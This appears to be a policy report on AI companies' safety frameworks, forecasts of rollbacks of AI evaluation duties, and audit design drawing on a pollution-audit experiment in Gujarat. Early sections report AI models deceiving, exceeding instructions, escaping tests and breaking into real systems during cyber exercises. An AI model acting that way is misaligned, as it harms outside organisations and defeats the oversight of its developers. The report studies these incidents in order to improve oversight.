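OpenAI has given the clearest public evidence that internal tests can halt work on a model. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, while some Astra training and testing continued. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Eleven days after the Astra finding, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the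 update as still planned, even though Astra might already have reached that level.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. By then the company had added what it calls a "blocking alignment evaluation", a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Staff cannot use a model until it passes.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. These faults affected its ability to work without human help, which OpenAI had expected to improve greatly, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1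 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

OpenAI held back a model with known faults, which JPMorgan failed to do in 2012. But the public does not know whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended this, or whether anyone had to overrule the people who wanted to launch. OpenAI also had outside reasons for caution. California was investigating it over the Hugging Face hack, and OpenAI signed the White House accord the day after the announcement. Holding the model back was also a limited sacrifice, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

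The case shows that a bad result can stop a release at a leading company, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The public learned of the case from a report in The Wall Street Journal, and a company can usually cancel an unannounced model without outsiders noticing.

### Late, short and missing tests

Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the added risk minimal, and then relaxed or removed several of the requirements it had missed.

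OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests at each release, with occasional deeper studies, because releases have become more frequent. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) noted accusations that the company had lowered its safety standards. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut testing time for new models from months to days. Automated tests can do in days what once took people weeks, so less time need not mean worse testing, but laboratory trials can't be sped up in the same way.

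A missing test caused more trouble in 2026. In September Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment left them connected.

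- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real.
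- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had trusted those statements too much. The models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and acted recklessly to finish the task. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

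More runs of the existing tests would probably not have given a warning, and a more imaginative test would have helped far more. The first three incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs. At that rate, 500 test runs would have had only about a 2% chance of showing such behaviour. Anthropic had never tested a model in an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When it later built a test that imitated the faulty environment, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and newer models did so about 30% of the time.

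Other companies had similar problems. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Meta reported that a model had escaped from one of its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, improved its monitoring, and set conditions for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It now isolates risky work from the internet and expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. This monitoring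 uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Outside reviewers later found gaps in one company's internal monitoring, and the company widened its coverage.

Accidents prompted most of these large changes. The frameworks had focused on what models could do if people misused them, and much less on whether the tests themselves were safe to run. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy listed cyber operations as an area under assessment until the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped them without explanation.

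### Learning or retreat

Some of the revisions look like corrections. Testing every six months instead of every three probably reduced protection only slightly, if the tests improved as Anthropic intended. Google DeepMind's additions and OpenAI's new safeguards against misbehaving models address dangers that the first frameworks barely covered.

Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is harder to judge. Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and that earlier versions of the policy already let it lower them if rivals lacked equivalent ones. They also think honesty about limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. The old policy had another flaw, since a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to conclude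 that the model hasn't crossed it. But Williams and Freund also argue that a real pause would have warned governments far more effectively than a published report, and that other companies may copy the retreat without publishing similar reports.

The timing of the rewrite counts against Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the threshold and that requirement. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank also changed a measure of risk when it became inconvenient. Unlike the banks, Anthropic announced the difficulty publicly. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, although it judged that the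 model had not crossed the threshold.

Dropping the promise to pause therefore seems to weaken future protection, though it removed no safeguard already in use. As with many of the state AI laws that were cut, the promise was dropped before it had ever stopped anything. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and still released Astra the next month, which weakens the argument that pausing alone would do a company too much harm. But a pause that lasted until someone invented a missing safeguard could take years, and no company has tested whether it could survive that.

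Laws can sometimes restore a risk category that a company has cut. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the EU's Code requires signatories to assess.

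## Which AI evaluation duties are most likely to be cut back

By the end of 2030, companies or lawmakers in the United States will probably have cut at least one duty to re-test AI systems on a schedule. Outside audits are also at considerable risk of being cut back, in both the US and the EU. The European Commission's power to take a dangerous model off the market looks much less likely to be cut. These forecasts are based on how often legislatures undo their own laws, adjusted for what has happened so far to bank guidance and AI duties.

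### How often legislatures undo laws

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa recorded every formal repeal of a provision in landmark US laws passed from 1951 to 2006. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he reported that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls steadily. The risk was 25% lower when the parties shared control of government, and 20% lower when the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber of Congress.

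Ragusa also estimated the chance that a single two-year Congress would repeal some part of the 2010 health care law. His estimates ranged from 52% if Republicans won only the House to 69% if they won the whole government. Congress repealed one provision, a tax-form requirement for businesses, in 2011.

Those percentages are high mainly because the law was so long. Ragusa guessed that it had about 1,300 provisions. If each had the same independent chance p of repeal, then

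1 − (1 − p)^1300 = 0.52

and p is about 0.06%. A law with 20 provisions would have only about a 1% chance of losing one in two years. Congress often repeals related provisions together, so this is a rough guide, but it shows why a short AI law can't borrow the 52%.

Ragusa and Nate Birkhead later collected major repeals from 1877 to 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes bursts of repeals when a united majority took over after a long time in the minority. For the Republicans who won Congress in 1994, a typical-sized increase in party unity raised the predicted probability of repeal by 208%, which would turn a 5% chance into about 15%. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* reports that one-party control of government by itself only weakly predicted repeal. He and Birkhead also found little evidence that lawmakers repeal laws to fix real defects, so a sponsor's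 claim that a rollback corrects a bad law is weak evidence that it does.

*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) found that laws written by strong, unified coalitions went longer without amendment than laws written by diverse ones. Ragusa, by contrast, found that laws passed under divided government were less likely to be repealed, at least over long periods. The two results may be compatible, because an amendment can strengthen a law. The difference matters for AI because any federal testing law passed in 2027 or 2028 would come from a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

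A 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found that US federal domestic programmes created from 1971 to 2003 were more likely to end once the partisan make-up of Congress had changed. *EU law revisions and legislative drift* (Borghetto and Maeder, 2014) examined 158 major EU acts from 1958 to 2003 and found that major revisions were more likely when decision-makers' preferences had shifted.

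The evidence that policies last comes from US state referendums. *How long do policy changes matter?* compares more than 800 state policies that narrowly passed or failed since 1900. Just under 80% of those that passed were in place 100 years later, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. That survival rate for passed policies implies an average loss of about 0.2% a year.

For a constant yearly risk h, the chance of rollback within n years is

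1 − (1 − h)^n

At 5% a year, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

| Yearly risk | Chance within 4 years (to the end of 2030) | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (the referendum rate) | 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% |
| 20% | 59% | 89% |

The referendum rate is almost certainly too low for AI duties. The study counts a policy as surviving if some version of it remains, so New York's rewritten RAISE Act would count as a survivor. Policies that affected more people or got more news coverage before the vote were also less likely to last. The study's best explanation for why policies last is that people stop thinking about most of them after the vote, but AI is still getting public attention. For an AI law already in effect, a 5% yearly risk of being cut back is a reasonable starting point, though that number doesn't come from a study.

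### Why the risk changes from year to year

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. They have not been out of power for long, having lost the House in 2022 and the Senate in 2024, and most of them want more AI regulation. Ragusa's findings therefore give little reason to expect federal repeals in the next two years, and there is no federal testing law to repeal.

The riskier date is January 2029, when a new president takes office. Recent regulations are easier to repeal then because the president who made them can no longer veto a repeal under the Congressional Review Act, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Congress Reviewed* explains. According to NOTUS's *How Far Will Republicans Push the Law to Undo Biden’s Agenda?*, Republicans used the law to overturn 16 Obama-era regulations early in Trump's first term, though Congress had used it only once before. Congress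 could do the same to a federal AI testing rule that an agency finished in late 2028.

The EU also elects a new Parliament in 2029, but pressure to cut red tape is already visible there. EPICENTER's *Speed Over Substance* (2026) reports that on 28 April 2026 the Commission proposed changes to its lawmaking guidelines to reduce red tape and speed up legislation. Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that routine use of omnibus laws, which amend many acts at once, can let EU institutions make changes that ordinary lawmaking would not allow as quickly or in the same form. The first AI omnibus left the model duties intact, but a second could change them within a year of being proposed.

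**Start dates.** Lawmakers made most of their cuts to state AI laws before anyone had to comply. Illinois's outside audits, which begin in January 2028, are now at that stage. Suppose the risk of a cut is 20% in 2027, 10% in each of the next two years and 7% in 2030. The chance of a cut by the end of 2030 is then

1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.93) = 40%

and half of that risk falls in the first year.

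A duty that survives its early years can still be cut later. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2018), which covers US agencies created from 1946 to 1997, found that an agency's risk of termination did not simply fall with age. It attributes this to politicians ending an agency only after they learn what it does. Ragusa's ten-year peak fits this explanation. California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so its risk of being cut back may not have peaked yet.

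A serious accident makes cuts to evaluation duties harder to defend for a while, and it can lead officials to restore a duty they had dropped. Trump signed his testing order after Mythos alarmed officials in 2026. This protection mostly covers tests for the kind of problem that just occurred.

### A scoring sheet and its misses

The record of bank supervision and AI laws suggests five questions to ask about any evaluation duty. Each "yes" scores one point, and more points mean the duty is more likely to be cut back.

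1. Can one official, agency or company withdraw the duty alone?
2. Do many firms, including small ones, have to pay for it?
3. If it quietly lapsed, would it take organised groups a long time to notice?
4. Must the company accept an outside tester whom it has to pay for or cannot choose?
5. Does a bad result block the use or release of a model?

The second question is about small firms because almost every AI duty already falls on a few large, well-organised ones. The fourth is included because California and New York both dropped requirements for outside audits. A company that controls its testers has less reason to lobby against a testing duty, though the tests may be less useful.

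The table applies the sheet to fourteen duties and treats two points or more as a forecast of a cut.

| Duty | Questions answered yes | Points | Outcome by December 2026 | Forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks: authority to stop a bad model | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | Cut | Yes |
| Banks: yearly model review | 1, 2 | 2 | Cut | Yes |
| Banks: comparing outputs with outcomes | 1, 2 | 2 | Kept | No |
| Biden's reporting order | 1, 3 | 2 | Revoked | Yes |
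| Colorado's impact assessments | 2, 3 | 2 | Repealed | Yes |
| New York State's release ban | 5 | 1 | Cut | No |
| New York City's bias audits | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | Kept | No |
| California's published frameworks | None | 0 | Kept | Yes |
| Illinois's outside audits | 4 | 1 | Kept so far | Yes |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | 2, 3 | 2 | Delayed | Yes |
| EU evaluation of general-purpose models | 4, 5 | 2 | Kept | No |
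| Anthropic's promise to hold back unsafe models | 1, 5 | 2 | Dropped | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2023 limits on release | 1, 5 | 2 | Loosened | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's internal approval | 1, 5 | 2 | Kept | No |

The sheet gets nine of the fourteen right, one more than guessing "cut" every time would. The points were also easier to assign with hindsight, so even this small advantage is doubtful.

The scoring sheet's misses are more useful than its total. New York State's release ban scored only one point because it was a law and covered a few large developers, but legislators agreed to remove it before the governor signed the bill. The EU's model duty includes the outside testing and the power to block release that US legislators kept removing, yet it survived, probably because it was already in effect and only Parliament and the Council together could change it. New York City's audit law scored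 three points and its text is unchanged, but few employers seem to post their audits, so the duty weakened in practice instead of being rolled back. The sheet also doesn't distinguish the banks' yearly review from their comparison of outputs with outcomes, perhaps because banks have their own reasons to want the comparison.

A simpler and more accurate rule is that a duty will be cut unless it is a law that has already taken effect. This rule is right for eleven of the fourteen duties, because all three laws in effect survived and eight of the other eleven duties were cut.

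This evidence is still thin, because the three surviving laws have been in effect for a combined total of less than six years. Even if each law had a 10% chance of being cut each year, it would be more likely than not that none had been cut in that time. The estimates below therefore depend mostly on legal form and start date, and only a little on the other four questions.

### Public opinion, incidents and company support

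The midterm elections in November suggested that politicians can lose votes by siding with the AI industry. Crypto and AI companies spent $250 million through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The companies had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Public First, which campaigns for AI regulation, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against it, in a statement quoted in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

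The midterm results are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, but Democrats won Congress in the same election, and many of those candidates might have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, points to voters' anger over AI data centres, but voters who don't want a data centre nearby may have no opinion about outside audits.

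The industry also still has allies in Congress. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that its super PACs won every safe race they entered. The super PACs had already begun to change tactics before the vote because of a backlash from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). If open campaigning fails, companies may focus more on lobbying over the details of bills, where they have had more success.

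Public concern also has to be strong enough to change votes. Ragusa's forecast for the health care law used the share of people who called the issue the country's most important problem, which was only 7%. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign, though the results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Public opinion probably protects duties that are easy to explain, such as reporting a hack, better than it protects rules on how often to test. Few voters noticed when California legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53.

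Some companies support particular duties. OpenAI backed the Illinois audits and asked California to widen its incident reporting. Companies that have already paid to comply also have less reason to want a repeal. But a company that expects a law to change will put off spending on compliance, as Maltzman and Shipan note in their project summary on Grantome. A duty that looks temporary may therefore have fewer defenders and be easier to cut.

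Support for federal regulation can also threaten state duties, because a single deal could strengthen audits and weaken several other duties. The June 2026 draft House bill would have overridden some state AI laws and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

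The AI hacks of 2026 are probably the strongest protection for incident reporting for now, because a politician who proposed ending it in 2027 would have to explain why the public should know less about the next hack.

### Estimates to the end of 2030

The percentages below are this reference's own estimates. A duty counts as rolled back if, by 31 December 2030, a legislature, agency or company formally narrows, delays, weakens or repeals it, or a court strikes it down. A federal law that overrides a state duty also counts, unless it replaces the duty with one at least as strict. Drift, where a duty weakens without a formal change, doesn't count. A rollback counts even if it corrects a mistake.

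| Duty | Main US version | US | Main EU version | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | California's SB 53 | 15% | Frameworks that companies give the AI Office under the Code | 15% |
| Reporting incidents | California's and New York's laws | 10% | The AI Act and the Code's deadlines | 20% |
| Testing before release | Trump's 2026 order on cyber abilities | 35% | The AI Act's evaluation duty | 15% |
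| Outside audit | Illinois's yearly audits | 40% | The Code's external evaluators | 45% |
| Power to block release | None yet; the estimate assumes Congress creates one by the end of 2028 | 35% | The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model | 10% |
| Periodic re-testing | Anthropic's risk reports; New York City's yearly audits | 60% | The Code's yearly assessment of company frameworks | 35% |

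**Publishing a framework** is a small burden for a large developer, and most of the leading ones wrote frameworks before any law required it. The estimated risk of rollback is 4% a year, or 15% over four years. In the US, the main danger is a federal law that overrides state laws and sets a weaker duty. If one chamber of Congress passed such a bill, the four-year estimate should rise to about 35%. In the EU, the duty could weaken when the Commission revises the Code, and the clearest warning would be a draft that let companies submit only a summary.

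**Reporting incidents** is the US duty least likely to be cut back, because even OpenAI wants California's version extended. New York's 72-hour deadline starts on 1 January 2027. If companies asked for more time or sued, the US estimate should roughly double. The EU estimate is higher because the Code's two-day deadline for incidents affecting critical infrastructure is strict and could be changed without a vote in Parliament. If companies met that deadline for a year without complaint, the EU estimate would fall to about 10%.

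The risk of cuts to **testing before release** depends heavily on the duty's legal form. A president can withdraw the US order alone, as Trump did with Biden's, and most of the risk comes after January 2029. Presidents of both parties have now ordered some form of federal testing, so a successor might well replace the order with something stricter, which keeps the estimate from being higher. It should fall to 15% if Congress writes the testing into law. In the EU, the Commission would first have to propose changing the Act. A second omnibus that reopened the evaluation duty would raise the EU estimate to about 40%.

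**Outside audits** have the worst record among the duties legislators have considered. The Illinois figure comes from the year-by-year calculation above. If the first audits take place in 2028 and auditors publicly report a fault that a developer then fixes, the estimate for the remaining two years should fall to about 10%. The EU's version is already in use, but it depends on a voluntary code that a harmonised standard could replace. A draft standard that included external evaluators would lower the EU estimate to about 20%, and one that left them out would raise it above 70%.

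The US has no general **power to block the release of AI models**. There is perhaps a 20% chance that Congress will create one by the end of 2028, since the White House has asked for a light national standard and Trump could veto a stricter law. If Congress does create the power, there is an estimated 35% chance that it will cut it by 2030, because the power will probably be new or not yet in effect when the next president takes office. The chance of both is therefore about 7% (0.20 × 0.35). A law that took effect immediately would justify a lower estimate.

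The EU's power is less likely to be cut back because it is in the Act and already in effect. If the Commission first used it to pull an American model from the market and the US government responded with tariffs, the estimate should rise to about 25%. If the Commission never used the power, the estimate should stay the same, because companies have little reason to fight a power they don't expect to face.

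**Periodic re-testing** has been cut back almost everywhere. The US bank agencies dropped the yearly model review, Colorado repealed its yearly assessments, and Anthropic doubled the interval between its full assessments in 2024. The work is repetitive and often finds nothing new, so whoever does it can reasonably ask to do it less often. A longer interval also looks like a technical change, so opposition to it is hard to organise. Some of these cuts will be justified, since re-testing a model that hasn't changed may add little.

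The US estimate combines two duties, either of which would count. Anthropic revises its policy often, which suggests at least a 50% chance that it will lengthen or drop the schedule for its risk reports. New York City has perhaps a 20% chance of formally relaxing its yearly audits. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one cut is

1 − (0.50 × 0.80) = 60%

If Anthropic keeps to its schedule through 2027 and other companies adopt similar ones, the estimate should fall to about 45%. The estimate for the EU is lower because the Code's drafters already lengthened the interval between framework assessments before finishing the text, which removed the easiest target for cuts. A proposal to assess frameworks only after major changes would raise the estimate to about 60%.

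The six estimates are not independent. Excluding the power that Congress has yet to create, the chance that at least one of the five US duties is rolled back would be 88% if each rollback had separate causes. It would be closer to 60% if a single cause, such as a federal override or a hostile new president, decided all of them. The true figure is probably nearer 88%, because Anthropic controls its own policy but not state law, and a president can't rewrite that policy.

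## How evaluation duties could be made to last

The Federal Reserve withdrew the 2011 bank guidance by letter, and Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI testing order by signing another order. A law is harder to undo, but legislators can cut it back, and New York City's law on hiring tools lost much of its effect without anyone changing the text. A lasting duty therefore needs protection from officials, legislators and companies, who can each weaken it in different ways.

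### Binding later governments

In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislators rely on procedure to protect a duty they create, because they can't watch over it for the next twenty years. Their hypothesis, summarised in Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, was that much of administrative law exists to keep agencies under politicians' control. When an agency has to announce a change, gather evidence and hear objections, the duty's supporters have time to organise and warn their allies in the legislature, and each extra step favours keeping the existing rule.

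Public comment periods do not always favour the people a reform is meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla, 1998) examined public comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. A comment period on AI tests would probably attract more developers than members of the public.

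The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that groups that win a new agency know their opponents may one day run it, so they protect it with detailed rules. Their opponents, whose votes they often need, demand features that weaken it. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, he thought the initial choices were "normally far more enduring" than later ones. Supporters of AI duties should therefore fight hardest while legislators are working on the first version of a law, which is also when legislators have made most of their cuts.

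The fear of later opponents is realistic. Lewis (2002) found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik studied reforms after they passed and argued that the lasting ones break up the old alliance of interests around a policy and change who gains from it. A Washington Monthly essay, *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), adds that people who benefit from a law organise to defend it. But the referendum study *How long do policy changes matter?* found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. Bank validators did organise to defend the 2011 guidance, but their support did not save it in the end, so a profession may delay a rollback without preventing it.

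### Law for the duty, standards for the tests

The parts of a duty that seldom need to change should be set in law: who must test, which dangers they must test for, who may do the testing, what happens after a bad result and what the penalties are. No single official can then withdraw the duty. A standards body can write the test methods and update them as AI changes, without needing a new law.

The EU comes closest to this design. Its evaluation duty survived the 2026 Omnibus, but the EU left outside testing to the Code of Practice. Requirements that companies dislike paying for are more likely to last if they are in the law itself.

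Legislators who write evaluation duties into law can lock in the wrong requirement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the example of thresholds based on the computing power used in a model's initial training. Developers now gain more of a model's ability from later training and from using more computing power when the model runs, so such a threshold can miss dangerous models. One remedy is to let the standards body lower a threshold on its own but require a legislative vote to raise it.

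### The Gujarat audit experiment

AI developers usually choose and pay their outside testers. The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to file yearly emissions audits since 1996. Each plant hired its own auditor. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

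Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 240 plants to keep the old system and 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways.

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
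- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Near the end, the engineers also checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Under the new arrangement, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants the draw had assigned to them. This suggests the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not just attract better ones.

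The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, a fall that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. But nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Plants cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

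Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in the first year, so better auditors did not stop plants from avoiding audits.

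The regulator approved the changes in 2012 but did not issue them until January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the study. Software has since assigned auditors at random across the state. In August 2025 India adopted random assignment in national rules, but a government officer's findings override the auditor's, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules also do not require anyone to publish the audit reports, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*.

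### From factories to AI developers

Under the September 2026 White House accord and the Illinois law, each AI developer hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. Most proposals to keep AI auditors honest rely on accreditation, limits on conflicts of interest and the threat of losing a licence. Gujarat had versions of all three on paper while its auditors were falsely reporting that plants had passed, so these measures are unlikely to be enough for AI.

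Random assignment and central payment should transfer fairly well to AI audits, but rechecking is harder. Two engineers who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar readings if its emissions are steady, but two good AI testers may disagree about whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer may have changed the model between tests. A bonus for matching the rechecker's results could also lead auditors to copy the rechecker's methods, including any mistakes.

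The small number of developers is another problem. If each audit has a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies n audits escapes detection with probability

0.8^n

That is about 11% for an auditor with ten factories and 64% for one with two AI developers. A regulator would therefore need to recheck part of every AI audit, which is feasible when there are only a few developers.

The pool of testers is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the companies. A random draw from a short list may often pick someone with a conflict of interest or without the right skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work such as financial auditing. Longer assignments would make sense for AI too, because testers need time to learn a developer's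 systems.

The main lesson from Gujarat for AI may be that honest reports need penalties behind them. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could close a plant. If an AI auditor's honest report had no consequences, the developer could release the model anyway.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Proposals for outside AI assessment multiplied in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed design. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, and to rate how much confidence each audit deserves on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule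 out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one Congress created for auditors of company accounts after the Enron scandal. Lead auditors would own no shares in the companies they audit, and no audit firm would depend too heavily on one client. Other industries often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each, so AI would need a higher limit or auditors with other business. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a fund run by the regulator and an industry levy as possible ways to pay auditors, but recommend none because there is little evidence on how well they work.

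A rival idea is the independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check AI systems against public goals. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes the idea, describes a competitive market in which developers opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. If developers choose among competing verifiers, the market would share the central flaw of Gujarat's old system.

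States have moved cautiously. A bill in the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have had a state agency license verifiers, but the law the governor signed in April only requires a commission to evaluate the idea (Fathom, 2026). Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. California went further in September with a framework for verifiers and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). In December, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* on the Assure Act, which would also extend California's rules to more companies and to model development. At least one developer, OpenAI, has endorsed mandatory outside reviews at the federal level (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

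### Money, publicity and reasons

A legislature can weaken a duty by cutting the supervisor's budget, but an **industry levy** makes that harder. If AI developers together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, somewhat more than the £66 million a year that the UK AI Security Institute receives. Research by Stuart Kasdin, as described by the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, provides only indirect evidence for levies. It found that programmes were more likely to survive when Congress funded them through the tax code or as entitlements.

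A levy protects a supervisor's budget, but it doesn't stop the supervisor's leaders from weakening oversight. Fees from banks fund the OCC, and it still withdrew the 2011 guidance. A levy may also make leaders reluctant to upset the companies that pay it, especially if those companies can move elsewhere.

**Publishing results** mainly guards against drift. If a regulator had to report each year how many models it covered, how many failed a test and what the developers changed, outsiders would notice when the numbers fell. The same record would help them judge whether a reduction in oversight was a justified correction or an erosion. Nobody outside the bank agencies could tell which it was in 2026.

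Publishing detailed results can help attackers, or help developers train a model to pass the tests. Brundage and colleagues also warn that fear of bad press could lead assessors to soften their findings. Publishing only counts and short summaries, and giving the full report to the regulator and the company's board, would avoid most of these problems.

Officials cannot quickly roll back a rule if they must give **reasons and notice** before relaxing it. The OCC and the FDIC took about eleven months to narrow the grounds for MRAs (matters requiring attention) by regulation, while the Fed replaced the 2011 guidance in a day. The longer process did not change the outcome, but it made the agencies answer their critics in public. A US court can also strike down a regulation if the agency's reasons are inadequate.

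The same steps slow down improvements. A law can reduce this problem by letting the regulator tighten a test immediately, for six months, while it takes comments. The regulator would still have to finish taking comments before relaxing a test.

### Lawsuits, other regulators and automatic triggers

A regulator can let a duty lapse by never enforcing it. Since the 1970s, US environmental laws have let citizens sue polluters, or an agency that fails to do what the law requires. An AI law could give outsiders a similar right to sue when a developer skips a test or a regulator misses a deadline. Without such a right, neglect can become an argument for repeal. Industry in Gujarat asked a court to scrap the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them, though the court refused.

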